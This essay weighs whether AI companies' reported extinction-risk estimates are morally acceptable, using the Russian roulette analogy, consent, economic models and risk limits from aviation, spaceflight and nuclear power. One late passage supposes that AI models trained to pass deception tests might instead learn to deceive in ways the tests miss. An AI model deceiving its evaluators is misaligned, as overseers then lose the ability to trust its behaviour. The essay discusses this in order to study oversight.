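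Insiders' estimates should also be compared with a single shot, because they are totals for a decade or longer. Somebody who spun the cylinder and fired once a year would have an 84% chance of dying within ten years. Companies release many models, though, and each release may carry some of the risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses the 2% threshold that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed as his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction he would accept for the sake of AI. Aaronson meant this as a limit for AI development as a whole, and Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, warns against applying it to one release at a time. If 2% were acceptable for one new model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and after 35 such releases the chance that humanity had gone extinct would be more than 50%.

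Russell testified that he couldn't say where the widely quoted figures come from, and that putting a reliable percentage on the risk is "very difficult". But his argument doesn't require him to endorse the developers' estimates, because it concerns how people act on their own beliefs. Someone who fires a gun at a stranger, believing it is loaded, does wrong even if the chamber is empty.

Häggström's example is the danger that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which is the danger for which Compton set his limit. Three physicists studied it before the first test in July 1945 and thought it very unlikely, but they ended their written report, dated 1946, by calling further work on the question "highly desirable". Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge of the test did not, and Häggström judges them by what they knew at the time.

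The Russian roulette charge depends on what developers believe, so it doesn't apply to one who sincerely thinks, as LeCun does, that the danger is remote. Such a developer might be careless but isn't knowingly taking a large risk.

### Unknown odds

In Russian roulette, the player knows how many of the revolver's six chambers are loaded. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, and Häggström himself lists this as a difference between AI and simple thought experiments about risk. This difference might seem to make the comparison unfair to the companies.

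However, uncertainty about the odds does not lower them. If a six-chamber revolver is equally likely to hold no bullets, one bullet or two, the player doesn't know how many it holds, but her chance of dying from one shot is still one in six, because the possibilities average out to one bullet. An AI developer who thinks the pessimists may be completely wrong should already have lowered his estimate to reflect that. Hubinger's 10% might be this kind of average.

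Unlike a roulette player, developers can also reduce the risk before they take it. This difference helps defend only developers who do so, and those who could reduce the risk further by waiting have less excuse for taking it now. Hubinger's estimate already allows for future safety work, so subtracting the benefits of that work would count them twice.

Although Russell compares the companies to gunmen, he doesn't favor ending AI research, because it may be possible to reduce the risk. When the podcast's host asked whether he would press a button that stopped all progress in AI, Russell answered, "Not yet." He thought there was still a decent chance of guaranteeing safety.

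### Imposing a risk on other people

The third premise would be absurd if it covered even the smallest chance of death. Making toast exposes the neighbors to a tiny risk of dying in a fire. If everyone had a right not to be put at any risk by others, nobody could cook, drive or build a house without the whole neighborhood's permission. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes Robert Nozick's question for theories based on rights: how small does a probability of harm have to be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights?

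Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions to this problem. One is to set a threshold, so that only risks above a certain size violate a right. The other is to let people impose risks but require them to pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the right seems doomed unless somebody can adequately explain where the threshold lies.

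Judging a 10% chance of death does not require an exact threshold, because any threshold low enough to be useful would be far below 10%. The British ceiling, for example, is 1 in 10,000 per year. The exact threshold would matter if the chance of extinction were one in a million. Häggström imagines a driving maneuver with a fatal risk of 10⁻³⁰ and says he would not object to it. He thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe.

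Compensation helps even less with extinction than with ordinary accidents, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A company could in principle pay people in advance for bearing the risk. The economist Charles Jones values a 40-year-old American's life at about $10 million. At that rate, a 10% risk would cost $1 million per person, or more than $300 trillion for the United States alone. Even this is probably too low, since economists derive such values from small risks, and most people would want proportionately more for a large one.

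Extinction risk also can't be excused, as ordinary industrial risk can, on the grounds that each person's risk is small. A factory expected to kill one person a year among a million neighbors imposes a one-in-a-million annual risk on each of them, which each might reasonably accept. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, each of 8.2 billion people bears the full 10% risk and has as strong a complaint as if the company had imposed it on them alone.

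### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström's paper opens with a taxi carrying a passenger and their two closest family members. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release the model GPT-5, and points out three differences. The passenger knows the risk is 1%, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. Much more is at stake with AI, for good and for ill. The driver also asks the passenger first. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

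He is right about the third, but the second is doubtful. Each person could lose the same things in both cases, their own life and the lives of their family, but the benefits differ. If the passengers have 40 years left to live on average, a 1% chance of death shortens each passenger's life expectancy by about 146 days, in exchange for saving five minutes. Almost nobody thinks that advanced AI offers so little. The larger population multiplies the benefits as well as the deaths, so it doesn't determine whether the risk is worth taking. Extinction, unlike a car crash, would also prevent all future generations, but Häggström prefers not to rely on them and calls them "an impractical detour" when people alive today are already in danger.

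The example works better as an argument about consent. The driver would die in the crash along with his passengers, but he still needs their consent. This answers another objection to Russell's comparison, that AI developers are risking their own lives too. Russell acknowledged on the podcast that a chief executive in this position knows he may cause his own death and his family's. The developers' willingness to take that risk suggests that they sincerely think it is worth taking. But they stand to gain fame and fortunes that most people would not share, so a gamble that looks good to them might look bad to somebody who gets only the risk.

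Some moral theories don't treat the driver's question as essential. *Risk Ethics* explains that utilitarians, who judge an act by its total consequences, draw no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a danger and exposing someone else, and it calls this a problem for utilitarianism. A utilitarian who rejects Russell's third premise has to defend AI development by showing that the benefits outweigh the risk.

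### Whether a vote could stand in for individual consent

In medicine, informed consent gives each patient the right to refuse. Häggström draws on work by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why this doesn't transfer to large technological projects. If everyone in the world had a veto, one objector could stop any project, and most of the progress that made people richer would have been impossible. Without a veto, people can't opt out, so in Hansson's view whatever they have given shouldn't be called "informed consent".

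Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democracy. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters who understood it. "At present, we have none of this," he writes. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he proposes a more demanding test, the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Russell's standard is also collective. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, he explains that an open letter calling for limits on superintelligence was meant to ask developers to wait, not to demand a ban. They would wait until they can make such a system safe in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts.

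Democracies already impose risks on people who voted against accepting them. They license chemical plants and reactors, usually with limits on the risk to each neighbor. They have also conscripted soldiers, who faced a much greater chance of death and had no right to refuse. So if the third premise requires every individual to agree, it rules out some things that many people think a democracy may do. Conscription is a poor precedent for a commercial product, though, because governments generally defend it as a response to an emergency they did not choose.

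A national vote would also leave most of the people at risk without a say, since the United States has about 4% of the world's population. American children couldn't vote either, though they would also die in a catastrophe. A vote could make AI development more legitimate than it is now, but it would resemble the passengers' answer to the driver only if a worldwide majority agreed.

No such vote has taken place. American elections have not served as one either, since few voters treat AI as a major issue. In Jain's poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. This does not show that they consented, because they may have thought that nothing could be done or been more worried about next month's rent.

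Polls can at least show roughly what level of risk people say they want. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The university puts the risk of flying at a 1-in-30-million chance of death per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and says AI experts' assessments of AI risk are 30,000 times higher. If that multiple refers to yearly deaths, the experts' assessments amount to 4.5 million deaths a year, close to the average implied by a 5% chance of extinction over a century.

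The published Australian figure doesn't include a trade, and people have no reason to say they want AI to be more dangerous than flying unless they get something in return, so the figure is not quite a limit on acceptable risk. Noetel (2026), one of the survey's authors, reports that nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think the question crazy. He may be right, but he cites no poll on that trade.

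### How much risk the benefits could justify

Nobody gains much by playing Russian roulette, whereas AI might make people far richer and healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a chance of extinction those gains could justify. In his model, an imaginary planner chooses for everybody, without asking their consent, to maximize their total expected well-being.

In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* and carries an annual extinction risk δ. Society decides how many years to use it. Each further year raises everyone's consumption but risks losing everyone's life, so the planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches

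*g* ÷ δ

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States today at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they spend their extra money on less important things and value life more relative to additional consumption, so eventually more growth isn't worth the danger.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Economists describe this with a number, γ. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Jones supposes that AI produces growth of 10% a year with an extinction risk of 1% a year, so that *g* ÷ δ is 10. He gets very different answers:

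- If γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about 1 in 3.
- If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%.
- If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

If the risk is 2% a year instead, *g* ÷ δ is 5. That is less than the value of a year of life, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is. The break-even point is a sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7% a year. Jones says he made up his two risk figures for illustration, but insiders' estimates also fall on either side of the break-even point. The planner would use AI for a while at Hubinger's 1.05% a year, but not at all at the 2.9% a year that Amodei's estimate implies if it refers entirely to extinction within ten years.

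Jones's second model is closer to Russian roulette. It has a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds, and it gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. He also considers the extreme case in which success makes consumption infinite. With γ at 2, a year of life today is worth 6 units on his scale, and even infinite consumption would raise that only to 7. This gain would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7. Ordinary economic growth would deliver about half of that gain without AI, so the acceptable risk falls to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

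Longer lives change the result much more than greater wealth does. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
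| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing, since they imply that almost any gamble for infinite consumption is worth taking, and he notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. On that assumption, a one-in-six chance of killing everyone is far too great a risk to take for wealth alone, but it would be acceptable if AI also doubled everyone's lifespan. Pointing to AI's benefits is therefore a weak reply to Russell unless those benefits include much longer lives, and a company that makes this reply needs evidence that AI would provide them.

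The model leaves out several things that would lower the acceptable risk. Waiting may make AI safer, in which case society might do better to gamble later. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse. The model also uses one planner with one value of γ, which ignores disagreements between people, so millions of individuals might refuse a risk that the planner would accept. Jones points out that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people do, because they would gain most from extra consumption.

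The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since disease, aging and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day. In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. Building it then raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97% (1 − 40/1,400). He counts only people who already exist, so the calculation leaves out the loss of future generations, and he says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent. The omission matters in an argument about surgery, because a surgeon needs the patient's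 permission however good the odds are. Bostrom also notes that old and sick people have reason to want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people do, so a surgeon who operated on everyone at once would overrule many patients who had good reason to wait.

### "Someone else will build it"

Many insiders would answer Russell that if their company stopped, a competitor would take its place. Russell reports this view with some sympathy. On the podcast he said that a chief executive who stopped would just be replaced, and in his testimony he said Hassabis had told him that the companies were in a race they couldn't pull out of.

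Häggström accepts this as a partial explanation of what the companies do but not as an excuse. He compares it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, but together they produce a danger none of them wants.

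A company that stopped might still do some good even if its competitors carried on. Suppose its withdrawal reduced the chance of extinction only from 10% to 9.9%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would prevent 8.2 million expected deaths. A company can't dismiss that benefit on the grounds that a 9.9% risk would remain.

The reply is stronger if the company is safer than its competitors, since its withdrawal might then make extinction more likely. The company would be less like someone playing roulette than someone who takes the gun to handle it more carefully. But several companies have believed this about themselves. Häggström recounts that distrust of DeepMind was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to both Anthropic and xAI. At most one of these four can be the safest, and whatever each did for safety, the same reasoning has increased the number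 of competing companies.

Governments can't use competition between companies as an excuse, because they can bind all the companies in their territory at once. Russell said that one chief executive had asked governments to regulate AI and found that they wouldn't. According to Russell, the executive now regarded a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because it would force governments to act. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reported that China and the European Union had taken a stricter approach, while India had chosen light regulation and the Trump administration had tried to scrap most state-level rules.

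Governments can make the same reply about each other, since an American ban would not bind Chinese companies. Häggström answers that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is a good reason to think an agreement is possible, but not that it is certain. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less scrupulous developers or tempting countries to cheat in secret. A government that tried to negotiate limits and failed would still have done its duty, so the fourth premise is most convincing as a charge against governments that don't try.

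### How accurate the probability has to be

The objection about consent applies to any risk clearly above ordinary industrial risks, even if it is far below one in six. If Hubinger's 10% is ten times too high, developers are still imposing a 1% chance of death on everyone within a decade, the same risk the passengers refused at the bridge. That is about 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the British ceiling for a member of the public. If his estimate is 1,000 times too high, the risk is about 1 in 100,000 per year. Democracies let chemical plants impose that much risk on their neighbors without asking each of them, so the lack of individual consent would no longer be an objection specific to AI companies.

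Weighing the benefits requires a much more precise estimate of the risk. In Jones's model, the highest acceptable risk is 7.1% if γ is 2, consumption becomes infinite and lifespans don't increase. The 5% median from the survey of AI researchers is below that limit and Hubinger's estimate is above it, so an error of a factor of two can change whether the risk is acceptable. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would be 30%, and both risks would be acceptable. Deciding therefore also requires a good estimate of how much longer people would live.

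The reply that someone else will build the technology anyway depends on how much the risk would change if one company stopped. Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25% don't measure that change, because both estimates cover what all the companies do together.

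## The argument that no other industry would accept this risk

Russell compares AI executives to gunmen. Other critics compare AI companies to airlines, carmakers and refineries, and say that no other industry would accept this risk. Their argument makes a factual claim, that companies elsewhere would stop work if their own experts gave a 10% chance of disaster, and a policy claim, that AI companies should therefore have to meet the same standard. Other industries might be that careful and still have standards that don't suit AI, and if they were reckless, that wouldn't excuse AI companies.

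### A plane, a truck and a refinery

In *The Ai Dilemma*, a 2023 talk about the new language models, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. They asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it said there was a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone aboard. Raskin repeated the comparison in a television interview, transcribed in *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, and the presenter, Lester Holt, replied that he would stay at the gate.

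The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, to which 738 of about 4,271 researchers responded. Only about 150 of them, chosen at random, saw the question about failing to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, so half gave at least that. A random sample of 150 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is too small to undermine the comparison. The wording is a bigger problem. Harris and Raskin spoke of extinction, but the question also covered a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A version of the question that did not mention loss of control had a median answer of 5%, as in the 2023 survey. Most of the respondents were also not insiders, so they resemble aeronautical engineers in general more than the engineers who built this plane.

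The basic finding is better supported than the sample size suggests. In the larger 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, so people already worried about AI don't account for the result.

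The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objects that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while the AI figures are "just made-up numbers". But no regulator would let an airline carry passengers in a plane whose risk nobody could calculate, so this objection does little to show that the risk from AI is acceptable.

The carmaker version of the argument covers what companies say as well as what they build. In his June 2026 essay *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames. Ford adds that it can do nothing about this as long as "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport was mocking an Anthropic report on AI that improves itself. He argues that a company must stop immediately and try to stop its competitors if it believes such warnings, and that if it doesn't believe them, it is frightening millions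 of people to enrich its shareholders.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had already used Ford as an example in the same way. Commenting on a Google DeepMind paper, he imagined Ford admitting that its cars might "decide to just start running over crowds of people" and calling this a long-term research challenge (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Carmakers act on much smaller risks. In August 2021, after about a dozen battery fires and no deaths, General Motors recalled every Chevrolet Bolt it had made, roughly 140,000 cars. About 1 in 10,000 had caught fire. The company halted production for months and told owners to park outdoors, away from other vehicles.

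The comparison is unfair to AI companies in one respect. If Ford stops selling dangerous trucks, its customers are safe from those trucks, whatever other carmakers do. But if Anthropic stops developing AI and a competitor builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, Anthropic's customers die too. So the excuse that competitors will go ahead anyway, which sounds absurd from Ford, is at least relevant for an AI company, although it fails if the company's own work adds to the danger.

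The most technical version of the argument comes from the former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote MIRI's essay on reliability. Refineries sort their risks by likelihood and severity on a grid called a risk matrix. They often round likelihoods to powers of ten, which makes hundreds of separate risks easier to compare. Well-run American companies tolerate a risk in the orange part of the grid only while they schedule repairs, and they may shut down the whole plant over a risk in the red part. The highest risk they routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death.

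The engineer then plots human extinction at 5–10%, the median from the survey of AI researchers, and has to extend the grid to fit it. According to the essay, a mature industry that took such a risk seriously would halt operations at once and keep its most senior experts on the problem until their estimates fell much lower. An international ban on superintelligence might reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research might reduce it by another factor of 10. Even if both worked as well as the engineer hopes, a 5% risk would fall only to 1 in 20,000.

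The engineer concedes that the matrix ignores AI's benefits. A more damaging admission, in a footnote, is that refinery companies will try everything, "often including motivated reasoning", before they accept that a risk belongs in the red zone. The claim that no other industry would accept this risk therefore needs testing against what industries have done as well as their rules.

### NASA's limits for astronauts

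NASA openly accepts risks far above a refinery's. Its contracts with Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station set a limit of 1 in 270 for "loss of crew". *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements* defines this as the chance that an accident kills or seriously injures a crew member during a 210-day mission, including launch and re-entry. According to an interview in Boing Boing (2011), the limit is not stricter mainly because debris and micrometeorites have seven months to damage the docked spacecraft's heat shield. NASASpaceflight's *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks* (2017) reports that NASA also had a looser threshold of 1 in 150.

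*Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reported in 2017 that neither company had yet met the requirement. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, records that NASA judged Boeing to have met it in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020. Boeing's capsule failed to reach the space station on an uncrewed test in December 2019, four months after NASA's approval. It carried two astronauts there in 2024, but its thrusters malfunctioned and NASA brought it home empty.

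SpaceX lost nobody in its first five years of flying crews, but it made fewer than 20 crewed flights in that time. A capsule ten times as dangerous as NASA's limit allows would still have had about an even chance of completing that many flights without a death.

A risk of 1 in 270 over 210 days is about 0.65% per year, so Hubinger's 1.05% is only 1.6 times what NASA allows for an astronaut in space. NASA accepts a higher risk for Moon missions. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives a threshold of about 1 in 30 for each of the first two Artemis landings, from launch to splashdown. It puts the risk to Apollo crews at 1 in 10.

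NASA has accepted a 10% chance of disaster, the same figure that critics say no industry would tolerate. That risk applied to three people at a time, all volunteers and most of them former test pilots.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle was a winged spacecraft that launched with an external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. Nobody could shut down the boosters once they were lit, and the crew had no way to escape in many kinds of accident. In January 1986, on the program's 25th flight, *Challenger* broke apart after hot gas leaked through a booster joint, and all seven people on board died.

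The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, Feynman observed, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

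NASA lost *Columbia* and another seven astronauts in 2003, and it retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68. If the true risk had been the engineers' 1 in 100, there would have been a 39% chance of losing at least two Shuttles. At the managers' figure, the chance would have been about one in a million.

After *Challenger*, NASA's managers could no longer say they believed the risk was small, but NASA flew 110 more shuttle missions. Near the end of the program, the estimated risk was still 1 in 90 per flight, three times what NASA later allowed Boeing and SpaceX.

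NASA's managers gave an estimate of the risk a thousand times lower than the estimate from the people who worked on the hardware. The published estimates from AI companies show no such split, since Amodei's 25% is higher than the minimum Hubinger gave. If managers tend to understate the dangers of their own projects, that is a reason to take Amodei's number more seriously. But he may also have motives that NASA's managers lacked, such as making his product sound powerful.

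### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted farther forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that if the sensor failed, the pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. Boeing therefore did not class the failure as catastrophic, so the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not stop the design.

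In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The flight recorder showed that something had repeatedly moved the stabilizer. Joe Jacobsen, then an FAA engineer, says in PBS's *Boeing's Fatal Flaw* that a stabilizer malfunction is "probably the fastest way to kill yourself in an airplane".

That December, FAA analysts estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they expected to grow to some 4,800 aircraft. A congressional committee made the analysis public a year later. If each plane flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the rate would be one crash per 29 million flight hours, about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

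The FAA left the plane in service. It had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and Boeing was working on new software. At the FAA's projected rate of one crash per 29 million hours, the fleet of about 350 aircraft had only about a 2% chance of a fatal crash in seven months. But a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, 14 weeks after the analysis, and killed 157 people. The true risk was probably much higher than projected.

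*Who Will Rid Us of This Cursed Plane* (Wise, 2024) recounts that the second crash of a Boeing MAX led to a worldwide grounding. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal case, and the plane returned to service with revised software.

The 737 MAX is the clearest counterexample to the factual claim that no other industry would accept this risk. Aviation has some of the strictest risk limits of any industry, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formally estimated that the plane's risk was far above one of them. The FAA still let airlines sell tickets to passengers who did not know about the estimate.

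### Core melts

Nuclear power has a longer record to compare with its targets. The world's commercial power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total. In that time, three accidents have melted a large part of a reactor's core:

- At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and nobody died of radiation.
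- At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, a power surge during a safety test destroyed a reactor that had no full containment building. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from a few thousand to tens of thousands.
- At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. The evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did.

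Five melted cores in 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American benchmark of one per 10,000. Counting Fukushima as one event gives three accidents, or one per 6,700 reactor-years. Reactors that exactly met the benchmark would have had two accidents on average and a 32% chance of three or more, so the worldwide record does not prove that the industry missed it. Either rate is far higher than the one in a million that Russell says people accept. At that rate, the chance of even one core melt would have been about 2%.

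The comparison is a little unfair to American regulators, because their benchmark never applied to Soviet or Japanese plants, and they proposed it only after Three Mile Island. Counting smaller accidents at early reactors, such as the 1966 partial meltdown at Fermi 1 near Detroit, would make the record worse.

NASA knowingly accepted the accident rate of the later Shuttle flights in advance. Nobody in nuclear power did the same, but most countries kept their reactors running after each accident, when the record was public. Germany was an exception, deciding after Fukushima to close all its reactors and shutting the last in 2023.

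### Three chances in a million of igniting the atmosphere

Arthur Compton is supposed to have set a limit of about three in a million on the chance that the atomic bomb project would destroy the earth. This is the closest precedent for AI, because it concerned everyone's death. Critics often cite it as proof that scientists once took such risks far more seriously. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* traces the number to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, based on a conversation with Compton. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above the limit, but the calculations put it at "slightly less".

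There are several reasons to doubt Buck's account. She was writing at least 14 years after the events, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for the calculated risk to fall just below the limit. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied in 1976 that anyone had ever found such a probability and said ignition was "simply impossible". Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives no number and describes a different standard. He and Robert Oppenheimer agreed that nobody should make the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea.

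In Buck's favor, Compton lived for three years after her article appeared and never disputed it. AI Impacts thinks he probably did set the limit. He may instead have mentioned three in a million as an illustration, which Buck turned into a rule. The memoir's version would be harder for AI companies to meet, since they would have to show that a catastrophe is impossible rather than very unlikely.

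Even if the story is accurate, a few scientists and officials made the decision in secret, so it is not an example of a public standard. A three-in-a-million chance of killing the 2.3 billion people then alive also amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, which few people would call negligible except during a world war.

A later case in physics is better documented. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, newspaper reports suggested that it might destroy the planet. Physicists at the European laboratory CERN calculated that the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter was at most two in 100 million, and they called this bound safe. Another physicist, Adrian Kent, objected that the bound still allowed 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would let an experiment go ahead if it were certain to kill 120 people. By comparing the risk of extinction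 with the risks allowed under radiation rules, he arrived at a limit of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, or 10⁻²² counting future generations. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on such limits well before anyone proposed to run it.

### Risks to a few people and risks to everyone

The claim that no other industry would accept this risk is false if it means that other industries always stay within their risk limits, or always stop when they find they have exceeded them. NASA kept flying the Shuttle, and the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying.

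A narrower claim seems true: no industry has knowingly run a risk anywhere near 10% of killing the public at large. The risks that NASA accepted were to crews of three to seven. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people, and the chemical industry's worst accident, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, killed several thousand. Extinction would kill more than a million times as many people as Bhopal.

Governments have taken larger risks than any industry. Ted Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, recalled that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy put the odds of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. Such a war could have killed hundreds of millions of people. But Kennedy was trying to end a confrontation with a hostile power, and hardly anyone thinks the risk he took should be a standard for companies.

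### Whether other industries' limits suit AI

One problem with the policy claim is that other industries don't share a standard. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, so many use one in a million per year for an individual's death. Limits on large accidents differ far more. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British authorities accept a frequency of one in a million per year for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities accept only one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Holding AI to "the standard of other industries" could mean either figure, and they differ by a factor of 100,000.

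Many AI developers would also object that critics are asking a young industry for evidence that no young industry has ever had, because the older industries had decades to learn before they had numerical limits. The first full-scale American nuclear power plant opened in 1957, and the country's safety goals date from 1986. Aviation regulators derived their limit of one in a billion per flight hour from the accident record of earlier airliners. Testing alone could never show that an aircraft meets that limit, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains that reliability becomes harder to demonstrate as the target gets stricter, because engineers must allow for rarer combinations of events, which they are less likely to have imagined.

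The reply is that the older industries learned from accidents that humanity survived. NASA grounded the Shuttle after the loss of *Challenger*, regulators grounded the MAX after its second crash, and Germany gave up nuclear power after Fukushima. The AI industry could not learn this way if its first major accident killed everyone, so it needs more evidence of safety in advance than the older industries did, even though it is young and has less.

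MIRI's engineer explains why it may not be enough for developers to learn from small failures. People notice evident failures, such as a flat tire on the road, in normal use, but they discover hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the trunk, only in an emergency. AI researchers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them. If they then train the model to pass that test, they may teach it to be honest, or only to deceive them in ways the test misses. In the second case, an evident failure would become a hidden one, and the record of small failures would look better than it should.

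Another objection is that a risk limit for one plant or aircraft design should not apply to an entire technology. The risks of a whole technology add up, and society often accepts a total that no regulator would allow from one factory. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and no government plans to ban cars. Multiplying the yearly extinction risks calculated earlier by the 8.2 billion people alive gives expected deaths that can be compared with this:

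- Hubinger's minimum of 10% in ten years comes to 86 million deaths a year, about 70 times as many as road traffic.
- The AI researchers' median of 5% in a century comes to 4.2 million a year, or three and a half times as many.
- The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 400,000 a year, a third as many.

By this measure, AI's risk is far above any that society accepts from a technology if the insiders' estimates are right, but not if the superforecasters' estimate is right. Like Jones's model, the measure counts extinction as no worse than the same number of expected deaths, which makes AI's risk look more acceptable than it would if extinction counted as worse.

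Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators adjust risk limits for scope. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. A limit for all of AI could likewise be looser than a limit for one model. But the risk tolerated from the whole industry would have to be divided among the companies, so none of them could use all of it.

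Developers can also point out that risk limits apply mainly to operation. A nuclear engineer may design an unsafe reactor on paper without breaking any limit, because the design alone can't cause an accident. Much of what AI companies do is research, and regulators usually give researchers more freedom than they give operators of commercial plants.

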